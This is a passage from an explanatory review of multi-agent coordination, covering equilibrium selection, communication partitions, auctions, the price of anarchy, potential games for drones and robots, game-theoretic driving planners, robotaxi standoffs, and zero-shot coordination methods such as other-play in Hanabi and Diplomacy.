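*Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) studies cases in which talk among all the agents ends in deadlock. It assumes that a group reaches an agreement only if all members expect the same cost under it, none gains by breaking it, and no other agreement would help some members without hurting others.

Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on their road. If all three talk, the sensible plan puts two on one road and one on the other, but the two who share will envy the third. Sending all three down one road removes the envy, but then each would rather switch. No plan avoids both problems. If nobody talks and each driver picks a road at random, all three choose the same road a quarter of the time, and their expected total delay is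 6.

If only two of the drivers can talk, they agree to take different roads. Both have the same average cost, because they can't predict which road the third driver will take. Whichever road the third picks, the drivers split two and one, and the total cost falls to 5, the lowest possible.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version for congestion games in which each agent picks one of m identical resources, and each extra user raises the cost by at least as much as the last. The designer divides the agents into groups whose sizes are multiples of m and puts any left over in one group smaller than m. Each full group spreads evenly over the resources, and members of the smaller group each take a different one. The split is then as even as possible, which minimises both the total cost and the highest cost to any agent. With seven drivers and three roads, groups of three, three and one would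 always produce a 3–2–2 split.

Keeping some agents uninformed can also help outside congestion games. The paper reproduces a three-agent game of Aumann's in which every Nash equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 1. They can get 2 each if two of them secretly agree on one of two plans and the third thinks both plans are equally likely. If the third agent knew which plan they had chosen, it could get 3 by switching, leaving the others with less.

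The deadlock result depends on the assumption that envy stops people from agreeing. The three drivers could draw lots for the empty road, but the model allows only definite plans, not lotteries. Dividing them into groups doesn't remove the inequality either, because the driver left out always shares a road and has a cost of 2, while the other two have an average cost of 1.5. The method also fails when everyone knows that one resource is better than another. If there are two agents and one resource costs 10% more, the agent who gets it envies the other.

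### Paying for agreement

Compensation can make an unequal outcome acceptable. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction called TACo for agents who must settle on one of several options, such as different equilibria.

1. The agents take turns. On its turn, each agent names the option that is currently best for it, counting both its own costs and any payments promised so far.
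2. Naming an option commits the agent to pay every other agent a fixed amount of some tradable asset if that option wins.
3. When the auction returns to an earlier state with the same agent to play, the fixed amount shrinks.
4. The auction ends when every agent is nearly indifferent among the options still in play. The agents adopt the most frequently named option and settle the payments for it once.

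In the paper's example, option 1 costs agent A 10 and agent B 7, while option 2 costs A 4 and B 9. A names option 2 and promises B a payment, which lowers B's net cost for that option to 7.8. B still prefers option 1, which costs it 7, and names it, but the payment B promises in turn raises its cost for option 1 to 8.2. A names option 2 again, which lowers B's cost for it to 6.6, and B accepts. This option has the lower total cost, and A compensates B for choosing it.

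The agents broadcast only the name of the option they currently prefer, and keep their costs and the value they place on the asset private. Im and colleagues prove that the auction always ends in agreement, up to a small tolerance, after finitely many steps. They don't prove that it picks the best option, and the order of turns can affect the result. The theory assumes that agents don't plan ahead, so it doesn't rule out an agent getting a larger payment by pretending to be reluctant.

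In 1,000 simulations, four aircraft chose among 24 safe orders of arrival at a waypoint by trading carbon credits in an auction. The median auction took 53 steps and the longest took 380, or 53 seconds and just over six minutes at one broadcast per second. The total cost was the lowest possible in at least three-quarters of the runs, and at worst 20.3% higher. Stopping the auction after five steps raised the median excess cost from zero to 182.7%.

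Naming one of 24 options takes almost 5 bits, so a typical auction broadcasts about 250 bits, even though the paper describes the method as coordination without direct communication. The method also relies on a central coordinator to work out the safe orders and on some way to enforce the payments.

### The price of having no channel

In the give-way game, one shared random bit recovers everything that identical vehicles lose by being unable to communicate, and the benefit is larger when collisions do more damage.

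Rosenschein and Genesereth concluded that agents need at least minimal communication, such as identifying themselves, to settle on one of several equally good joint moves. This is slightly too strong, because agents that can already see some difference between them can use a built-in convention instead. When they can't see any difference, even a very small amount of communication helps a lot.

A random signal is much less useful when agents have private information. In the earlier example, where going first is worth 10 to a vehicle with an injured passenger, a fair light gives an average total of 7.5 out of a possible 11, because it makes the injured passenger wait half the time. A message could help, but a driver with no injured passenger would also like to claim one. In a Battle of the Sexes experiment that Agranov describes, players with private information exaggerated, but free-form chat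 still raised coordination to 85%.

Payments could reveal which driver has the injured passenger, since that driver gains 9 from going first instead of second and the other gains only 2. But the vehicles would then need a channel for bids, a way to enforce payment, and enough time to finish before they reach the passage.

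## How are equilibria used to run networks, robots and vehicles?

Even if separate machines all reach the same equilibrium, it may be bad for the group. Engineers who use games to control machines therefore have to choose the payoffs carefully, in addition to choosing a method for reaching an equilibrium.

### When the only equilibrium is a bad one

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects can each shorten their own sentence by informing on the other, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where both inform. Machines can face the same dilemma. Suppose two robots share a radio channel and can each transmit at low or high power. High power gets a robot's own data through but drowns out the other's.

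| Radio power | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **High** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

High power is a dominant strategy for both robots, so they end up with a total of 2 instead of the 12 they could have had.

The economist Arthur Pigou described a milder case in 1920. Many drivers travel between the same two towns. A wide road always takes an hour, while a narrow one takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is faster unless everybody uses it, in which case both take an hour. In equilibrium everybody uses the narrow road, so every trip takes an hour.

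If a planner instead sent a fraction x of the drivers along the narrow road, the average journey in hours would be

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1 = (x − ½)² + ¾.

The average journey time is shortest, at ¾ of an hour, when half the drivers take each road. The equilibrium average is 1 hour, which is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3 times as long. This ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome is called the price of anarchy. The equilibrium is slower because each driver who joins the narrow road delays everyone else on it but considers only their own journey time.

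The price of anarchy can be much higher if the narrow road clogs up more suddenly. If that road takes x¹⁰ hours, everybody still uses it in equilibrium, but the average journey under the best split is about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

A toll can correct this. If the toll on the narrow road is worth half an hour of a driver's time, an even split is an equilibrium, because drivers on the narrow road spend 30 minutes and pay the toll, while drivers on the wide road spend 60 minutes. *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (Marden, 2007) used tolls this way to reduce congestion among simulated drivers who learn which route to take.

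### Designing the payoffs

Machines have no preferences of their own, so an engineer can choose payoffs that lead them to a good equilibrium. Marden's dissertation applies this idea to sensor coverage, traffic routing and Sudoku puzzles.

Many of these designs rely on potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996. In a potential game, there is a single function W of the whole strategy profile, and whenever one agent changes its action alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as W does. For every agent i and any two of its actions aᵢ and bᵢ,

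uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Suppose the agents take turns and each changes its action only if it gains. Every change raises W, so the agents never return to an earlier profile. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the changes must eventually stop, which happens only when no agent can gain by changing its action alone. That profile is a pure equilibrium, so every finite potential game has at least one. Matching pennies is not a potential game, since its two agents would keep switching forever.

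An engineer can turn a team's objective into a potential game by setting each agent's payoff to its marginal contribution. This is the value of the team's objective minus what that value would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent does, so when the agent changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as the team's objective. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (Smyrnakis and Veres, 2016) calls this payoff "wonderful life utility" and tests its own method for potential games on simulated robots that patrol a warehouse or carry a heavy object along a corridor.

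Suppose drone A can watch a bridge worth 10 or a dam worth 8, and drone B can watch the same bridge or a field worth 1. The team gets the value of every place that at least one drone watches. A drone's marginal contribution is the value of its place, or 0 if the other drone is there too.

| Drone A | Drone B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Team total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dam | Field | 8 | 1 | 9 |
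| Bridge | Bridge | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge | Field | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Dam | Bridge | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Drone A starts at the dam and drone B at the field, for a team total of 9. If B moves first, it goes to the bridge, the total rises to 18, and neither drone has a reason to move again. If A moves first, it goes to the bridge, and the total rises only to 11. B then stays at the field because it would get nothing at the bridge. Both results are equilibria, and the order of moves determines which one the drones reach.

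When agents seek payoffs, engineers usually define the price of anarchy as the worst equilibrium's total divided by the best possible total, so a higher number is better. In the drone example it is 11/18, or about 61%. According to *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021), many such designs guarantee at least half of the best total at every equilibrium. The drones would come close to that limit if the dam were worth 9.9 and the field 0.1, because the worse equilibrium would then total 10.1 out of a possible 19.9. A careless design that gave each drone the full value of whatever it watched would do worse even with the original values, because both drones would always go to the bridge, for a total of 10.

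Some randomness can steer the drones towards the better equilibrium. In log-linear learning, agents take turns choosing, and each picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the payoff it would get and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. In a potential game, the share of time that agents spend in each profile is then proportional to e^(βW). With β = 0.5, the drones spend about 94% of their time at the dam and the bridge. A higher β raises this share, but drones stuck in the worse equilibrium then take longer to leave it.

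The engineer could also change the payoffs. Suppose two drones that watch the same place each get 40% of its value instead of nothing. B would then leave the field to share the bridge, since 4 is more than 1, and A would leave the bridge for the dam, since 8 is more than 4. The only equilibrium left is the best one. But the same rule can lower the team's total in another situation. If A could watch only the bridge and the field were worth 3, B should watch the field, for a total of 13. B would share the bridge instead, because that gives it 4 rather than 3, and the team would get 10.

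*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) proves that this trade-off holds whenever agents know only which places they can choose and how many agents are at each. Payoffs that raise the guarantee for the worst equilibrium necessarily lower the guarantee for the best one. With a little information about the whole system, agents can do better than this limit allows. For problems where agents share costs, *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows how to calculate the price of anarchy with a linear program and how to design the agents' costs to improve it.

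### Agents that lose sight of each other

The drones don't negotiate, but each has to know where the other is before deciding whether to move. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies what happens when agent 1 can no longer see what agent 2 is doing. Agent 1 still knows the possible payoffs of each of its actions, so it can replace the unknown payoff with a stand-in, such as the highest, lowest or average of them.

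In one example, three agents have a single equilibrium with a total payoff of 3 − δ, where δ is a small positive number. Once agent 1 can no longer observe agent 2, every reasonable substitute for the missing information leads the agents to an outcome with a total payoff of 5δ. If δ is 0.01, the total falls from 2.99 to 0.05.

Brown and colleagues prove that, however little agent 2 affects agent 1's payoff, there is a potential game in which hiding agent 2 from agent 1 makes the team lose almost all of its payoff. A tiny error can reverse agent 1's choice between two nearly equal actions. The other agents then respond to the wrong choice, and a long series of such steps can lead the team to a much worse outcome.

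Small games are partly protected because they have room for only a few such steps. Suppose agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff by at most ε, on a scale where the team's best result is 1, and the game has K strategy profiles. If the agents use log-linear learning with a very high β, and agent 1's stand-in lies between its lowest and highest possible payoffs, they end up with a result of at least 1 − 8εK. With ε = 0.001, two agents with two actions each have four profiles and keep at least 96.8% of the best result. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

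Brown and colleagues also found that hiding an agent from more of its teammates can help. When all agents have the same payoffs and only agent 1 can't observe an unimportant agent, log-linear learning may lead to a terrible result. If the other agents can't observe it either, and all assume it is doing whatever suits them best, the team gets within ε of the best result. The researchers stress that this is not yet advice for designers.

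This can happen with the two drones. Suppose each drone ignores any drone it can't see. Cutting the link that lets B see A removes the bad equilibrium, because B then always goes to the bridge and A takes the dam, for a total of 18. If only the other link is cut, A goes to the bridge and B takes the field, which removes the good equilibrium and leaves a total of 11. If neither drone sees the other, both go to the bridge and the total is 10.

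Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) turned this effect into a method in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*. A planner first computes an equilibrium, then lets an agent see another only if that one is in a place the agent could reach and would prefer to its own. The better equilibrium requires A to see B, because B is at the bridge. B doesn't need to see A, because B can't reach the dam. If no agent has two equally valuable options and the agents can all choose different places, the chosen equilibrium becomes the only one. It would stop being an equilibrium if any agent could see fewer of the others.

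The method solves the selection problem without negotiation, but the planner has to know every place's value and which agents can reach it. It guarantees only that the result is no worse than the worst equilibrium with full information, so a planner who starts from the drones' worse equilibrium will make that equilibrium permanent.

Some patterns of missing links leave no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose three drones can each watch a place worth 10 or a place worth 9, and each sees only the next drone in a ring. Each wants to watch the place that the drone it sees is not watching. Three drones can't all do this with only two places, so at least one always wants to move. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) reports problems without an equilibrium in its simulations of agents that ignore those they can't see, so it limits the simulations to ten rounds.

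A team can still have a performance guarantee when some agents can't see others. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) proves this for a coverage game with four agents, one of them blind and another isolated. With the best possible payoffs, the team is guaranteed at least half the best total.

### Robots that move without messages

*Decentralized and Communication-Free Multi-Robot Navigation through Distributed Games* (Reily, Mott and Zhang, 2020) presents a method for moving a group of robots to a common goal without messages between them. Each robot knows the goal and can see nearby robots and obstacles. A robot's cost function is lower when the robot is closer to the goal, farther from obstacles and about the right distance from its neighbours.

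At every time step, each robot sets up a game between itself and the robots within its sensing range.

1. It starts by assuming that it will stay where it is.
2. It estimates the move that would most reduce each neighbour's cost.
3. It works out its own best move against those estimates, leaving out any move that would cause a collision.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until its answer stops changing, then moves.

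The estimates depend on the robots sharing a design, because each robot predicts what its neighbours will do by assuming that they have the same kind of cost function and the same goal. Even so, two neighbours may be solving different games, since each can detect robots that are out of the other's range.

Reily and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers a robot's cost. They also give a proof that the robots' strategies approach a stable equilibrium, as long as the push away from obstacles doesn't outweigh the pull towards the goal and the other robots. They don't claim that the robots reach it, because a robot can move only so far in one step and every move changes the game for its neighbours. The second proof is less convincing because it treats each robot's progress separately. A step that would lower a robot's cost if its neighbours stood still may not do so when they all move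 at once.

The evidence comes entirely from simulations, with 100 trials in each of three settings: a field of small obstacles, an area with large square ones, and a moving goal. The robots made steady progress, kept close to the intended spacing and stayed clear of obstacles. Without the spacing term in the cost function, they bunched together, and without the obstacle term, they passed much closer to obstacles. Adding 10% noise to the sensors made the full method worse, but it still did better than these reduced versions and a method that sent the robots straight toward the goal. The comparison didn't include robots that could exchange messages, so it doesn't show how much communication would improve the results.

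### Vehicles that plan for everyone

Planners for self-driving vehicles face sharper conflicts, because vehicles often have different destinations but need the same stretch of road. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes work from 2020 that treated yielding at an intersection as a game of Chicken and then extended it to several vehicles in continuous motion. In these larger games, a strategy is a vehicle's trajectory over the next few seconds, and the planner looks for a set of trajectories, one for each vehicle, that forms a Nash equilibrium.

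Such games are usually too complex to solve exactly, so planners usually compute a local equilibrium, in which no vehicle gains by making a *small* change to its plan. A plan to pass another vehicle on the left may be part of a local equilibrium even if passing on the right would be better, because shifting the path gradually from left to right would produce plans that end in a collision.

The solver used in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) starts with a guess about every agent's plan and simulates the resulting motion. It then approximates the game near that motion with a simpler one, solves that with a formula and uses the solution as its next guess. When the plans stop changing, they form an approximate local equilibrium.

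The equilibrium the solver finds depends on its initial guess. For two agents crossing paths, Peters and colleagues found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and the agent that went first had a slightly lower cost. For three agents, they found eight kinds. In two, the agents all circled each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, they passed one at a time, with a different order in each.

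Planners often use their previous plan as the initial guess for the next one, because this is much faster. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) notes that the passing order its solver finds depends on this guess. This does little harm in a traffic simulator, where one program computes every driver's trajectory. On a real road, each vehicle has its own solver and its own previous plan, so two vehicles can compute opposite passing orders and collide, as in the give-way game.

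Some planners avoid multiple equilibria by making one vehicle the leader, which commits to a plan, and the other the follower, which responds. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes this model as more natural when one vehicle clearly commits first. But if both vehicles assume they are the leader, both will go. Peters and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the leader drove too aggressively.

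### Inferring which equilibrium the others follow

Peters and colleagues proposed that a robot should work out which equilibrium the people around it are following and then follow the same one. In games with three agents, their robot began with 50 random guesses about everyone's plans and solved the game starting from each guess. Every tenth of a second, it compared the other agents' positions with those each solution had predicted, and gave more weight to the solutions with more accurate predictions. It then followed its own part of the solution with the most weight.

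Over 100 simulated meetings between three agents, the robot that inferred the equilibrium lowered the costs of all three, compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. With five agents, the benefit to the robot itself was even larger, because a random choice is less likely to match the others when there are more equilibria. However, each planning step with five agents took 3.2 seconds on average, far too slow for a robot that should update its plan every tenth of a second. The program ran on a single processor thread, so faster versions are possible.

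The simulated people always followed an equilibrium of the robot's own model, and the method assumed that they had already agreed on which one. Real pedestrians and drivers may not agree on an equilibrium or follow one. The method also does not handle the case where two robots using it meet, because neither has settled on an equilibrium for the other to infer.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, address that case. In their method, a vehicle keeps both equilibria open and has an "opinion", a number that is positive if it leans towards going and negative if it leans towards giving way. It estimates the other vehicle's opinion from how that vehicle moves. If z₁ and z₂ are the two opinions, the first changes at the rate

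−dz₁ + ρ tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂)),

and the second follows the same rule with z₁ and z₂ swapped. The constants d, ρ and κ are positive. The function tanh is roughly equal to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1.

Subtracting one rule from the other shows that the difference between the opinions, w = z₁ − z₂, changes at the rate −dw + 2ρ tanh(κw), which is close to (2ρκ − d)w when w is small. If 2ρκ is greater than d, any small difference grows until one vehicle clearly leans towards going and the other towards giving way. In one of the paper's examples all three constants are 3, so the growth rate is 15 and a tiny difference doubles about every 0.05 units of time.

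The method breaks ties by amplifying whatever small difference in position, timing or sensor noise exists between the vehicles. If the difference is exactly zero, it stays at zero and the vehicles remain tied. The vehicles must also watch each other's movements before they commit, so the method can't help agents that make a single simultaneous choice.

Qi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated narrow corridor with a side path, where one vehicle has to pull over to let the other through. Some vehicles always followed equilibrium A, and others always followed equilibrium B, which reverses the two vehicles' roles. A third type followed the rule that the vehicle closer to the conflict area goes first. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each pair got through.

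| First vehicle | Second: always A | Second: always B | Second: rule | Second: opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **Always B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Rule** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Opinion** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two vehicles with different fixed equilibria never got through, which illustrates the mismatch problem. Two vehicles that both used the rule failed 24% of the time, mostly when they were almost equally close to the conflict area and noise or delay made them reach different conclusions.

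A fixed order of priority can't produce a tie like this, but it can leave a robot waiting needlessly. In another simulation, two robot arms had to sort cubes on a shared table. When one arm always had priority, the other kept waiting even when something had delayed the first. The arms succeeded in 11 of 20 trials this way, compared with 3 without any coordination and all 20 with the opinion method.

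These results are strong, but they all come from simulations. The two vehicles in the corridor also knew each other's destination and had the same list of equilibria. The guarantee covers only two agents choosing between two options, and Qi and colleagues say that extending it to more agents or options is not straightforward.

### Robotaxi standoffs

Robotaxis from one company run similar software and often meet on narrow streets, so they seem a likely place for such failures. On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user posted a video of driverless Waymo cars stuck on a San Francisco street. Two cars stood in the middle of the road, blocking a third that was coming downhill. Waymo said two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The cars had no passengers, and a man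 in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with them.

The incident shows that cars from the same fleet can get in each other's way badly enough to need human help. It isn't evidence that they failed to break a tie, because the contact is enough to explain why they stopped, and Waymo didn't say in its statement whether either car had been waiting for the other or what either expected the other to do.

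Qi and colleagues cite two 2024 reports of cars from the same company blocking each other at a narrow intersection and in a parking lot. They argue that identical software left the cars unable to take different roles. This explanation is plausible, but the reports are news videos, which can't show how the cars made their decisions.

Standoffs also happen between different companies' vehicles. In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab in Austin got stuck between two Waymos. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes posts by a passenger, who said one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while the other came up behind. If that account is right, a driving error caused the standoff, not a choice between two reasonable plans.

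Investigators would need the cars' logs to establish that a standoff happened because the cars failed to break a tie. The logs might show, for example, that each car kept waiting because it predicted the other would go. A company could then fix the problem within its own fleet by sending every car a priority rule in a software update.

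## Why do agents trained separately fail to coordinate?

Many agents now learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that led to high rewards. Training produces a policy, a strategy that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. Researchers often study coordination in common-payoff games, where all agents receive the same payoff and so have no conflict of interest.

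In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by changing its own policy, every agent would gain, so the joint policy couldn't have been the best. But a game can also have poor equilibria, and learners often settle on one.

### Learning a safe but worse equilibrium

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. In the paper's climbing game, agent A picks the row, agent B picks the column, and both receive the number in that cell.

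| Climbing game | b0 | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is a0 with b0, but learners tend to end up at a1 with b1:

1. Both agents start by acting at random. Against a random partner, A averages −6.3 from a0, −7.7 from a1 and 3.7 from a2, so it comes to prefer a2. B comes to prefer b2 for the same reason.
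2. Once A mostly plays a2, B gets 6 from b1 and only 5 from b2, so it switches to b1.
3. Once B mostly plays b1, A gets 7 from a1 and only 6 from a2, so it switches to a1.

Neither agent can now gain by changing alone. When B mixes b0 and b1, A should try a0 only if B plays b0 more than 77% of the time.

Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, proved that agents can reach a pure equilibrium in a broad family of games even if they see only their own actions and rewards. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the best equilibrium. They also mention earlier work by Lauer and Riedmiller on learners that make optimistic assumptions about their partners. In the climbing game, an optimistic agent could remember only the highest payoff each action had produced. A would value a0 at 11, a1 at 7 and a2 at 6, and B would value b0 at 11, so they would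 find the best outcome. Remembering only the highest payoff is risky if payoffs vary by chance, because one lucky result can make a bad action look good.

Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between equally good equilibria. In the passing-side game, both sides of the road have the same highest payoff, 1.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, a single training run controls all the players, so they develop their conventions together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each run produces robots that always swerve the same way and never crash with each other. But if some runs settle on left and others on right, robots from different runs crash half the time.

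Cross-play measures this by pairing agents from separate runs. If J(A₁, B₂) is the average payoff when run A supplies the first player and run B the second, the cross-play score of the two runs is

½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

More training wouldn't help the robots, because both runs have already reached a perfect equilibrium. The designers need a training method that leads separate runs to compatible policies. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, because the agents have to succeed the first time they meet.

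### Other-play and the lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0, the tenth pays 0.9, and the strangers share no labels for the levers.

A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine better levers and gets 1.0 every time. Agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do much better if they all chose the odd lever, but self-play never selects it.

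Other-play changes the training objective so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. It looks for the joint policy π that maximises the average, over random relabellings φ, of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here φ renames parts of the game without changing its rules or payoffs. In the lever game, it can shuffle the nine better levers but always leaves the odd one in place. If each agent pulls the odd lever with probability x and otherwise pulls one of the nine, the average payoff is

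0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

This is 0.11 at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at x = 1, so other-play picks the odd lever. It would do so even if the reward for that lever were only 0.12. The choice works only if the partner also uses other-play, because an agent trained by ordinary self-play would never pull the odd lever.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in the right order, and the maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player during training. The researchers added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading method, and to a version of SAD that also learned to predict which cards were playable. They trained 12 agents with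 each method.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card, but a partner from another run responded by playing its second card. Other-play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but not all codes. One agent trained with it used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card".

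Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

### When other-play has several solutions

Other-play can have several incompatible best policies, though Hu and colleagues had assumed it has only one. Treutlein and colleagues showed this with an example in which two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. The agents get 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

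The agents can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can either both repeat their choices or both switch, which is the ambiguity Janssen described for human players. Either plan averages 0.5 and is optimal under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Training runs found both plans about equally often, so agents from separate runs would average about 0, no better than choosing at random in both rounds.

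Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, the function was a randomly generated neural network. Choosing among up to 32 policies this way brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

However, the researchers found this unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary function have already communicated about how to break ties. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

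*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such details matter. The researchers trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 22 variations of the code, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents from different variations scored an average of 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same variation. The small difference suggests that these details matter little, but one research group wrote all the variations. Separate companies might interpret the algorithm itself differently.

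### Keeping training random

A simpler method has nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave agents a larger bonus than usual for acting unpredictably during training. After training, the agents always took the action their policy gave the highest probability.

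The researchers illustrate the effect with a game in which both agents receive the same payoff:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on either First-First or Second-Second, so agents from separate runs score 0 on average when paired. Against a partner that acts at random, the first two actions give an average reward of 1/3 and the third gives 1. A large enough bonus for random play keeps the partner close to random, so the agents learn to prefer the third action, which is safe with any partner.

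Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy wherever training starts. That policy also treats interchangeable options alike. In Hanabi, the size of the bonus made an enormous difference to cross-play:

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
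| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The method fails when good coordination requires agents to trust each other to act precisely. In another of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. Pairs that train together can use the signal as a code, but agents from separate runs may have learned opposite codes and lose 10 points when paired.

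If showing the animal lowers the reward by 3, the large bonus works. Alice learns to show it, Bob guesses correctly and they get 7. If it lowers the reward by 8, showing the animal is still better than quitting, because it leaves them with 2. But Bob's guesses are so random during training that Alice learns to quit instead. Something similar seems to happen in Yokai, where a bonus large enough to close the gap also stops the agents from learning to play well.

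### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give orders to their units simultaneously. In the "no-press" version they can't send messages, but they still need each other's help. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches the attacker's.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% of the available score against top human players, after a statistical adjustment for luck.

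DORA did much worse in the full game, where an equal share of the score is 1/7, or 14.3%. The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games. The "human-based agent" also learned by self-play, but it chose only from moves suggested by a network trained on human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
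| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% or 3.2% |
| Human-based agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-based agent | 2.2% |

DORA and the human-based agent each lose badly when surrounded by copies of the other, so a difference in skill can't explain these results. Even two runs of DORA are incompatible. The researchers attribute this to the runs reaching different equilibria, which fits the results well. Different equilibria do no harm in the two-player version, because the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable.

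Starting from human play isn't always enough, because self-play can drift away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised departures from human play throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as though each player were maximising

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u is the expected reward, τ is a policy that imitates people, D measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

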